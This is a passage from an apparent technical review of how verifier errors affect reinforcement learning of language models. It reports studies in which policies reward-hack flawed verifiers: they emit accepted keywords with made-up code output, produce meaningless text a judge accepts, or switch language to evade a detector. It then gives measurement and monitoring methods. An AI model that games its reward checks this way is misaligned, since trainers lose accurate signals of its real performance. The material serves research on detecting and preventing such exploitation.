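Random errors delayed learning, as theory predicts. False negatives that depended on format also delayed it, as the model first dropped the format the verifier rejected and then learned the arithmetic. Although the learning curves looked delayed, some runs had not caught up by step 500. OLMo was still 13.5 points behind when half of its correct answers were rejected at random.

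When the verifier accepted near misses, the false-positive rate rose to almost 1 by about step 50. If the right answer is 1,043.92, a tolerance of 10% accepts anything from about 940 to 1,148, so a rough calculation is enough. Once nearly every answer earns a reward of 1, the groups produce almost no updates and learning stops. Training with "Certainly" plateaued at a similar level. At that plateau, Qwen still solved 90.0% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 91.0% after clean training, while OLMo solved 82.6%, compared with 96.2%.

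The two keywords had very different effects because using a keyword could change the rest of a model's answer. With "Certainly", a model opened with the word and then did mostly correct arithmetic. With "python", it wrote something like a program and then made up the output, since it had no way to run code. For the sum above, whose answer is 79.637, it gave −33.054 and still earned the full reward.

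Writing code is not harmful in itself. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right about twice as often when it wrote code, so a verifier with this flaw might well have improved that model. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which Egashira and colleagues also trained, never wrote "python", and the flaw had no effect on it. Otherwise the pattern held in three runs with different seeds and in a shorter run with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model.

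### Conditional advantage and initial frequency

To predict whether rewarding a pattern will lead to a plateau or a collapse, Egashira and colleagues define its conditional advantage:

C(t) = (1/|Sₜ|) · Σ A*(yᵢ), summed over the answers yᵢ in Sₜ

Here t is the pattern, Sₜ is the set of sampled answers that contain it, and A* is the advantage an answer would have under a perfect verifier. For example, two groups of four answers might have true rewards 1, 0, 0, 1 and 1, 0, 0, 0. If the pattern appears in both correct answers of the first group and in one wrong answer of the second, those three answers have advantages of +1, +1 and −0.58, and C, their average, is 0.47. A positive C means that answers with the pattern tend to be better than the other answers to the same prompt.

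The researchers then trained OLMo about 60 more times, each time with a verifier that accepted any answer containing a particular three-word phrase. Every phrase appeared in 5% to 15% of the untrained model's answers. Four of them show the main outcomes:

| Phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final oracle reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |
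| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

A phrase with a positive conditional advantage becomes more common as correct work does. Training then plateaus, even if the phrase was fairly rare at first, because the reward reaches its maximum before the model has mastered the task. If a phrase with a negative conditional advantage is common, the model also learns the bad habit that accompanies it, and training collapses. If the phrase is rare, it tends to disappear, and the model ends up close to the result it would reach with clean rewards. The verifier still accepts every answer containing the rare phrase, but correct answers account for more of the rewards and seldom contain it, so reinforcing them probably makes the phrase rarer.

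Frequency may matter less than the last two phrases suggest. "Reason step by" is part of the prompt's instructions, and the collapsed model repeated those instructions without answering. Copying the prompt is unusually easy to learn. The experiment also can't show what happens to phrases much rarer than 5%.

The effect also depends on how reliably the verifier accepts the pattern. When it accepted "python" only 80% of the time, training was slow but did not fully collapse, and Qwen began to recover after about step 100. At 50%, the models did not exploit the keyword at all. If writing "python" never leads to a correct answer, its average reward is just the acceptance rate, 0.8 or 0.5, while the average reward for doing the arithmetic is s. Doing the arithmetic therefore gives a higher average reward once s exceeds the acceptance rate, which is impossible when the verifier accepts the keyword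 every time.

### Two results that error rates would not predict

Egashira and colleagues also cut the near-miss interval in half, so that the verifier accepted wrong answers only above the right one, or only below it. This verifier accepts fewer wrong answers and has a lower initial false-positive rate, yet the models ended up worse, especially OLMo. With a tolerance on both sides, the right answer is in the middle of the accepted range, so aiming for it is the safest way to earn the reward. A one-sided tolerance puts the right answer at the edge. If the right answer is 1,000 and the verifier accepts 1,000 to 1,100, a model that is often off by 20 does better by aiming for 1,050, so training pushes it to overestimate.

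The other verifier rejected every answer in English. At first, this meant rejecting almost all correct answers, so J was close to zero. If such errors were random, learning would almost stop. With ρ1 = 0.99, a prompt of medium difficulty would need roughly a hundred times as many updates. But the models were only delayed, because they learned to get around the rule. Qwen switched to Chinese. OLMo added repetitive English words that made the language detector misclassify its answers, which shows that a model can also learn unwanted behaviour by avoiding false negatives.

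### Verifiers that score well and train badly

The errors in these experiments were artificial, but Huang and colleagues found the same problem in a real verifier. They combined a rule-based checker with a language model that rechecked any answer the rules rejected. One version used an off-the-shelf model with 1.5 billion parameters, and another used the same model after fine-tuning on verification examples. On a fixed set of answers that the rules had rejected, the off-the-shelf model recognised 49% of the correct answers and the fine-tuned model recognised 62%. The share of accepted answers that were correct also rose, from 68% to 73%.

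Training reversed the ranking. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 55.0 on six maths benchmarks when trained with the rules alone, 57.3 with the off-the-shelf model added, and 55.6 with the fine-tuned one. After about 450 steps, the fine-tuned verifier's reward rose sharply while the reward from GPT-4o, the oracle, fell steeply. The policy had stopped solving problems and was producing meaningless text that the verifier accepted. The 55.6 comes from the run's best checkpoint, so it understates the damage.

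The gap was larger on other data. On a harder set of maths problems, the policy scored 58.7 with the rules alone and 55.5 with the fine-tuned verifier. After training on general science questions, the corresponding scores on GPQA-Diamond were 41.4 and 35.9, compared with 36.4 before any training. The reward from another kind of model-based verifier, which gives a verdict without writing out its reasoning, stayed within 0.004 of the oracle reward throughout.

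The off-the-shelf model also accepted meaningless text in tests, but the policy didn't exploit this. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) explain this with a quantity they call exposure, which is how often the starting policy produces a pattern multiplied by how often the judge accepts it. Only 19 of 174,760 answers from their untrained 1.5-billion-parameter policy contained such a pattern, so they used fine-tuning to make 14 known patterns more common by controlled amounts, then trained the policy against seven judges.

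The policy exploited a judge in 12 of 36 runs. The pattern with the highest exposure took over first in all 12, while the pattern that the judge accepted most often took over first in only 6. Huang and colleagues compared two verifiers, one fine-tuned and one off-the-shelf. The policy exploited the fine-tuned verifier in all three runs on hard problems and the off-the-shelf one in only one run, although the fine-tuned verifier was more accurate on the policy's ordinary answers (97.9% against 93.3%).

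All the exploitation happened on hard problems. Lyu and colleagues attribute this to the extra weight GRPO gives rare successes, which makes the advantage of an accepted exploit about 2.6 times as large on a hard problem as on an easy one. The ratio h/s suggests a second reason that doesn't depend on normalisation, which is that correct answers to hard problems are too rare to compete with exploits.

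The error rates of other verifiers also change during training. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a language model marks each answer against a list of criteria. With a weak judge, the training reward rose sharply while the reward from a panel of stronger judges levelled off. Gupta and Joshi report that, on medical questions, the share of newly credited criteria that should not have been credited grew from 39% to 65%.

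Deterministic checkers can also make errors that a model learns to exploit. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) studies a task in which a model must infer a logical rule from labelled examples, but the checker tests only whether the output reproduces the labels. Models trained with this checker listed the labels instead of finding a rule. A stricter checker, which also required the output to work on a logically equivalent version of the task, eliminated this shortcut.

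### Why some false positives do not spread

The leaky unit tests that Zhang studied are a counterexample. Zhang trained models on the same 250 Python tasks with either the original tests or the extended ones, using five seeds for each. Gupta and Joshi report that the original tests inflated the training reward by about 8 points but left accuracy on other tasks almost unchanged. Wrong programs that passed the tests did not become more common over 800 steps.

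A likely reason is that each leaky test accepts a different bug. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, tested this with a tiny model that multiplies single digits. For each of 64 prompts, the verifier accepted one particular wrong answer. They kept the verifier's false-positive rate constant and varied how many prompts shared the same accepted wrong answer. Before training, 12.8% of accepted answers were wrong. After training, 2.5% were wrong when every prompt had its own accepted wrong answer, and 16.0% were wrong when all 64 shared one.

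Because the prompts share parameters, each one that accepts a wrong answer makes the model more likely to give it everywhere, and each one that rejects it makes the model less likely to. When Li and colleagues gave every prompt its own copy of the model, the number of prompts sharing an error no longer mattered. A keyword that works on every prompt meets no such resistance. (The direction was less certain than the trend. At a higher learning rate, even errors confined to a single prompt spread.)

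Li and colleagues measure the share of accepted answers that are wrong, which is more informative here than the false-positive rate. Suppose 30% of a policy's answers are correct, 1.4% are wrong but accepted, and the rest are rejected. An idealised policy under a weak KL penalty would drop the rejected answers and keep the others in their original proportions. It would then be right 95.5% of the time, but its false-positive rate would be almost 100%, because the verifier would accept nearly all its remaining wrong answers.

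Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive when the share of accepted answers that are wrong, q, will grow. They assume that the verifier has no false negatives and that training follows the exact gradient. If z is the log-odds of q and p is the probability of acceptance, then

dz/dt = p(1 − p) · [(e − g)·(g − n) + q·|e − g|²]

Here g, e and n are the average directions in parameter space that make correct answers, accepted errors and rejected answers more likely. The first term in the brackets is positive if learning to prefer correct answers to rejected ones also favours accepted errors over correct answers. It can also be negative, which stops some errors from spreading. The second term is never negative and grows with q, so accepted errors can reinforce themselves once they are common.

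Moya and colleagues also prove that no one can detect this growth from the training record, because the prompts, answers, verdicts and gradients would be the same if all the accepted answers were correct. Evidence of drift therefore has to come from outside the verifier. The argument resembles Everitt and colleagues' mirror image.

### Wrong answer keys

*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls a wrong answer key inactive if the policy never gives the key's answer and active if it sometimes does. With an inactive key, every answer fails, so the group produces no update. An active key gives the prompt a negative J, so training reinforces the wrong answer.

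They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 maths problems with different shares of wrong keys. The inactive keys were strings that the model was unlikely to write. The active ones were wrong answers from the model's own latest rollouts, so they changed as the model did. These are average accuracies in per cent on six maths benchmarks and three benchmarks from other fields:

| Share of wrong keys | Maths, inactive | Maths, active | Other fields, inactive | Other fields, active |
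|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 24.8 | 24.8 | 27.7 | 27.7 |
| 10% | 44.5 | 38.2 | 60.9 | 56.8 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 37.0 | 58.0 | 52.6 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 35.5 | 57.2 | 49.1 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 35.0 | 54.7 | 46.7 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 21.7 | 51.8 | 25.8 |

When 90% of the answer keys were inactive, the model still gained 11 points in maths from the 80 problems whose keys were right. When 90% were active, it scored lower than it had before training. Between 30% and 70%, scores with the two kinds of key differed by less than two points in maths but by five to eight points in other fields, so testing only on maths would have missed much of the damage.

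Shared parameters can also help. With half the keys wrong, the model's most common answer to a problem at first became more accurate, even on problems with wrong keys, because the model applied skills it had learned on the other problems. Later, accuracy on the problems with wrong keys fell behind. Yang and colleagues use the early phase to correct keys. They replace a problem's key with the model's most common answer if that answer is becoming more common and has stayed the same over many passes. With half the keys wrong, this raised the maths average from 36.1 to 44.9 for inactive keys and from 35.5 to 41.9 for active ones.

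This vote uses the policy's answers instead of repeated verdicts, so it can contradict the verifier. But it would confirm any mistake the policy makes consistently. With 90% active keys, the repaired run reached only 25.1, about the level of the untrained model.

### How the asymmetry changes

With random errors, whether false positives or false negatives do more harm under GRPO depends on how often the policy already succeeds. The policy can learn to exploit systematic errors, triggering false positives and avoiding false negatives because both increase its reward. The false positive rate ρ0 therefore tends to rise, and the false negative rate ρ1 tends to fall.

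False negatives hurt OLMo more than false positives when the errors were random, but less when they followed a pattern. Random false negatives at a 50% rate lowered its score by 13.5 points, and random false positives at the same rate lowered it by 6.1. False negatives that depended on format lowered it by at most 8.9 points, while accepting near misses or a keyword lowered it by at least 39.

A policy can avoid a false negative only if the verifier accepts some other form of the correct answer and the policy can find it. This is impossible when the answer key is wrong or when the verifier rejects every answer in a subject. Real checkers can also reject correct answers for too many different reasons for the policy to learn to avoid them. On the general science questions, Huang and colleagues' rule-based checker recognised only 47% of correct answers, and the policy trained with it scored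 3.6 points lower than one trained with a verifier that missed fewer correct answers.

The starting value of J is therefore too low if the policy can learn to avoid the verifier's false negatives, and too high if it can learn to trigger false positives.

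## Measuring a verifier and choosing a remedy

A verifier's error rates depend on the answers it judges, so a trainer needs to measure them before training and again as the policy changes. The choice of remedy also depends on these measurements, because a remedy that reduces one kind of error can leave another unchanged or make it worse.

### Measuring the rates before training

To estimate both rates, the trainer needs answers whose correctness is known independently of the verifier. El Mansouri and colleagues set aside a fifth of GSM8K's 7,473 training problems. They left the reference solutions to half of these problems unchanged and altered numbers in the rest to make them wrong, which gave 747 correct and 747 wrong solutions. For programming tasks, they inserted bugs instead. They estimated ρ0 as the share of wrong solutions that the reward model accepted, and ρ1 as the share of correct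 solutions that it rejected.

They also prove how many examples are enough. Let m be the number of labelled answers in the smaller of the two sets. The estimated J is within a fraction δ of the true J, with probability at least 1 − η, if

m ≥ 2·ln(4/η) / (δ²·J²)

With 747 answers of each kind, the error in J is at most about 0.108 at 95% confidence. That is 23.5% of J for Llama3.1-8B-ORM and 18.4% for AceMath-7B-RM. Poor verifiers need far more labels, because the number needed for a given relative error is proportional to 1/J². Estimating J to within 20% of its true value takes about 340 answers of each kind at J = 0.8, 1,370 at J = 0.4 and 21,900 at J = 0.1.

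The formula is conservative because it has to hold for any pair of error rates. The normal approximation uses the measured rates and gives 95% margins of about 0.045 and 0.036 for the two reward models. With this approximation, about 130 answers of each kind would have been enough for a margin of 0.108. Collecting more answers for greater precision is seldom worthwhile, since a moderate error in J mostly changes the size of the updates.

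It matters more that the labelled answers resemble the policy's own. Changing a number in a correct solution often makes the solution contradict itself, as in "3 × 4 = 15". A policy that misreads the question can produce a wrong solution in which every line follows from the one before. A reward model may detect the contradiction but miss the misreading, in which case the ρ0 measured on altered solutions is too low. The estimate of ρ1 has a similar weakness, because reference solutions share a style that the policy may not use.

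Sampling answers from the policy itself avoids this problem, but a policy that succeeds 5% of the time produces only about 50 correct answers in 1,000. It is often more efficient to label some accepted and some rejected answers and then combine the results. Suppose the verifier accepts a share a of all answers, a share e of the accepted answers are wrong, and a share c of the rejected ones are correct. Then

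ρ0 = a·e / (a·e + (1 − a)(1 − c))

ρ1 = (1 − a)·c / ((1 − a)·c + a(1 − e))

The same formulas convert published audits into error rates. *TinyV* sampled four answers to each of more than 250,000 problems and found that 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were correct. If the checker rightly accepted nearly all the other answers, ρ1 was only about 10%.

Trusted labels can come from people, a much larger test suite or stronger models. In that audit, a rejected answer counted as correct only if two language models agreed that it was, and a manual review of 200 such answers found one mistake. Strong models are less reliable when they judge their own work. Zhang found that two frontier models were poor at recognising their own wrong programs when those programs had passed the tests.

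Labels on the policy's answers can also show which tasks are prone to verifier errors. Before training, Zhang audited each task by sampling 16 programs from the untrained model and counting those that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones. Tasks with more of these programs tended to produce more mistaken rewards during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80 (0.79 after controlling for difficulty). The share of false positives was 43.8 percentage points higher on tasks the audit had flagged than on clean tasks. The audit predicts where mistaken rewards will occur, but not how much harm they will do.

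### Monitoring during training

At each check, the trainer scores a fresh sample of the current policy's answers with both the verifier and the trusted source. If the error rates are constant, the average verifier reward is ρ0 + J·s, so when J is positive, it moves in the same direction as the trusted reward, but by less. For example, with ρ0 = ρ1 = 0.1, a rise in the trusted reward from 0.3 to 0.5 should raise the verifier reward from 0.34 to 0.50. If the verifier reward rises to 0.60 instead, the error rates have changed.

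A widening gap between verifier reward and trusted reward is a warning sign, but it can be harmless. For example, verifier reward will also rise faster than trusted reward when a policy stops using a format that the verifier wrongly rejects. False positives and false negatives can cancel out in the averages, so it is safer to count separately the wrong answers that the verifier accepted and the correct answers that it rejected.

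A large gap may do little damage if it stays constant. In Zhang's study of leaky tests, for example, training on the extended tests instead of the leaky ones improved accuracy on other tasks by only 0.20 points (90% interval −0.42 to 0.74).

In Plesner and colleagues' run with a 4-billion-parameter judge, the judge's reward kept rising after performance on real tests had peaked, so the gap between them widened. Part of this gap could come from a difference in tasks, because the judge scored training tasks and the tests scored validation tasks. Scoring the same answers with both the judge and the tests would remove this doubt.

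Precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, is a poor way to compare verifiers across runs because it also depends on the policy. For this reason, Plesner and colleagues do not attribute their small judge's lower precision to the judge alone. A fair comparison requires running both judges on the same answers.

Egashira and colleagues could estimate both error rates at every step from the 256 answers used for training, because an exact checker for arithmetic takes very little compute. They used each problem only once, so every estimate came from new problems. When labels are expensive, smaller and less frequent samples can still detect large changes. With 100 wrong answers, an estimated false-positive rate of 5% has a standard error of about 2 points, so a single check would probably reveal a rise to 15% but not to 7%. The sample should include hard problems, where exploitation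 tends to start.

### Finding what false positives have in common

If false positives are random, the wrong answers the verifier accepts should look like the wrong answers it rejects. Comparing the two groups can reveal a feature that the accepted answers share, such as an opening phrase, a programming language, a certain length or a number close to the right one. A direct test is to add the suspected feature to rejected wrong answers and see whether the verdict changes.

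A trainer who finds such a feature needs to know how often it appears in the policy's answers and whether it accompanies good or bad work. The conditional advantage measures the latter. Egashira and colleagues estimated both for three-word phrases, using 10,240 answers, 16 to each of 640 problems. They found 510 phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of the answers. An automatic search will therefore return many candidates, some of which will look suspicious by chance, so the trainer should test them on fresh answers.

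Some verifier flaws are harder to exploit than others. When Egashira and colleagues made the verifier accept wrong answers whose length fell in a certain interval, the false-positive rate usually stayed below 0.3 and training only slowed. The rate rose further when the interval was near 300 tokens, probably because answers also approached that length in clean training. A flaw is riskier when clean training would also move the policy towards it.

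### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Errors it addresses | Extra cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recheck rejected answers | False negatives | A small model call per rejection | Adds false positives |
| Correct the rewards numerically | Average bias from random errors | A calibration set | Does not identify wrong verdicts |
| Use a better verifier | Depends on the verifier | Often more computation per answer | May have new exploitable flaws |
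| Alternate with a trusted verifier | Systematic false positives | Trusted verdicts on some steps | Fails if trusted steps are too rare |

The numerical correction takes the least work, but GRPO cancels it when rewards are binary and J is positive. It is more useful when the size of the reward matters, as with several reward levels, several rewarded steps or a strong KL penalty. In *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, extra rollouts raised accuracy but did not close the gap to clean training, so they do not replace a remedy.

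**Rechecking rejected answers.** Suppose a second model accepts a share g of the correct answers that the verifier rejected and a share f of the wrong ones. Then ρ1 falls by ρ1·g and ρ0 rises by (1 − ρ0)·f, so J increases only if

ρ1·g > (1 − ρ0)·f

With ρ0 = 0 and ρ1 = 0.1, a model that recovers 80% of the mistaken rejections must accept fewer than 8% of the wrong answers. The opposite remedy is to have a second judge confirm every acceptance. If the two judges err independently, this reduces the false-positive rate from p to about p·q, where q is the second judge's false-positive rate.

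*TinyV* fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model to recheck rejections. Its 159,000 training examples were half correct and half wrong answers, and included artificial variants of correct answers in other formats. The model outputs only "True" or "False", because writing out its reasoning would have slowed training considerably. It added about 6% overhead to training.

In training runs on hard problems, the rule-based checker rejected correct answers that made up about 20% of all rollouts on average. ρ1, the share of correct answers rejected, was therefore higher than 20%. If half the rollouts were correct, it would be 0.4. Early in training, the checker found no correct answer for 50% of the prompts, compared with 35% according to the language-model labels.

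These are the accuracies in per cent after training with the rule-based checker alone and with rechecking:

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.6 → 68.7 | 62.7 → 69.1 |
| MATH-500 | 72.4 → 73.4 | 79.8 → 80.8 |
| AMC | 44.6 → 43.4 | 48.2 → 53.0 |
| OlympiadBench | 31.7 → 32.4 | 38.0 → 37.0 |

The largest gains are on HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 problems that the researchers chose because their answers are hard to check. The average gain on the other three benchmarks was 0.2 points for the first model and 1.6 for the second. The researchers also picked training problems on which the rule-based checker was known to reject correct answers, so training on ordinary data would probably produce smaller gains. However, they scored the other three benchmarks with that same checker, which may have rejected correct answers in unusual formats.

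A trainer could instead drop the problems whose answers are hard to check. After training on 5,000 problems with simple answers from another dataset, the two models scored only 53.0 and 55.8 on HardVerify-Math. These scores are lower than those from training on the harder problems without rechecking, although the datasets may also differ in other ways.

Cai and colleagues recheck rejected answers, which they call an appeal, and use the results to estimate ρ1 during training. Suppose the rules accept 400 of 1,000 answers, and a small model rechecks 60 of the 600 rejections and overturns 12. About 120 of the 600 rejected answers were therefore correct, and if all the accepted answers were too, ρ1 is 120/520, or 0.23. An overturned verdict is more useful than the rate because it identifies an answer that deserves a higher reward. If the trainer can recheck every rejection, using the new verdicts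 as rewards is better than using them only to estimate ρ1.

**Using a better verifier.** A larger judge can help, as the 30-billion-parameter one did in Plesner and colleagues' experiments. But higher accuracy on a fixed set of answers does not guarantee better training, as Huang and colleagues found with a fine-tuned verifier. A short trial run with trusted monitoring is a better test than accuracy on a fixed set.

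Repairing one flaw can also expose another. When Egashira and colleagues' verifier accepted any answer with "Certainly", Qwen reached a plateau. When it also rejected every answer in English, even those with the keyword, Qwen switched to Chinese, stopped using the keyword and was merely delayed. Removing only the language rule would have brought the plateau back. (OLMo collapsed under the same pair of rules.)

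**Alternating with a trusted verifier.** Egashira and colleagues also replaced the faulty verifier with a perfect one on some training steps. For flaws that cause a plateau, doing this on one step in ten mostly repaired the damage, and training resembled a delayed clean run. With the "python" keyword, which causes collapse, one step in ten only slowed the decline, while one in two prevented it.

As with a keyword that the verifier accepts only some of the time, doing the arithmetic earns more reward on average than using the keyword once its success rate exceeds the share of steps that reward the keyword. That share is 90% when one step in ten is trusted and 50% when one in two is. A keyword that does not interfere with the arithmetic is less of a problem, because the policy earns the most by using it in a correct answer.

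The models usually learned to do this. The false-positive rate still rose to 1, but the keyword now appeared alongside correct reasoning. The faulty verifier then accepted nearly everything, so the steps that used it produced almost no updates, and the models learned almost entirely from the trusted steps. At that point, a trainer could save computation by skipping the faulty steps.

The number of trusted verdicts needed depends on how many verdicts a run uses in total. Egashira and colleagues' runs had 500 steps of 256 answers, or 128,000 verdicts. Using trusted verdicts for one step in ten would require 12,800 of them, and using them for one step in two would require 64,000.

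### A worked decision with invented numbers

The figures in this example are invented. A team wants to train a model on maths problems using GRPO with groups of eight, no KL penalty and a rule-based checker. It also has a trusted judge that costs 5 cents per verdict.

The team first samples one answer to each of 1,000 problems. The checker accepts 280 and rejects 720. The trusted judge labels 140 of the accepted answers, of which 7 are wrong, and 240 of the rejected ones, of which 40 are correct. Scaling these counts up to the full sample implies that the checker accepted 14 of 614 wrong answers and rejected 120 of 386 correct ones, so the false positive rate ρ0 is 0.023 and the false negative rate ρ1 is 0.31. Allowing for sampling error, ρ1 could be from about 0.24 to 0.37, but false negatives are clearly the main problem.

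A numerical correction would have no effect here, so the team reads the 40 mistaken rejections. In 16 of them, the answer differs from the key only in its units, and a new rule fixes these. The other 24 have too many different causes for more rules to be practical.

The team then tries a small rechecking model on the remaining 224 labelled rejections. It accepts 18 of the 24 correct answers and 6 of the 200 wrong ones. Four of those six wrong answers gave two values, such as "12 or 15", when the answer key had one. A policy could easily learn to hedge this way, so the team adds a rule that rejects such answers.

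| Verifier | ρ0 | ρ1 | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original checker | 0.023 | 0.311 | 0.67 |
| With the units rule | 0.023 | 0.187 | 0.79 |
| With rechecking | 0.052 | 0.047 | 0.90 |
| With the rule against two values | 0.033 | 0.047 | 0.92 |

The last row is probably optimistic because the team chose its rules after seeing these labels, so the team confirms the rates on fresh answers. It also checks that the extra false positives do not outweigh the benefit on hard problems. On a problem that the policy solves 2% of the time, the gap in average advantage between correct and wrong answers rises from 1.68 with the original checker to 2.27 with the final one, compared with 2.57 for a perfect verifier.

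During training, the trusted judge labels 200 new answers every 100 steps, at a cost of $10 per check:

| Step | Accepted | Correct | Wrong but accepted | Correct but rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78 | 78 | 4 | 4 |
| 100 | 103 | 104 | 4 | 5 |
| 200 | 125 | 116 | 13 | 4 |

Between steps 100 and 200, the number of correct answers rises by 12. At constant error rates, the number of accepted answers should therefore rise by about 11, but it rises by 22. At the original ρ0, the verifier should have accepted about 3 of the 84 wrong answers at step 200, but it accepted 13.

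Nine of the 13 end with the claim that the result "matches the expected answer". When the team adds this sentence to 50 rejected wrong answers, the rechecking model accepts 41 of them. The phrase has a negative conditional advantage, so training could collapse if it spreads. Using the trusted judge on one step in ten might not be enough to prevent this. With 300 steps left and 512 answers per step, using it on every second step would cost $3,840.

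The team first tries keeping the rechecking model but giving it only the problem, the key and the extracted final answer, which removes the phrase from its input. The team then returns to the checkpoint from step 100, before the phrase had spread, and schedules the next check after 50 steps instead of 100. If the false positives return, the team will switch off rechecking. J would fall to about 0.79, but the remaining errors would mostly be false negatives, which are more likely to slow training than to make it collapse.
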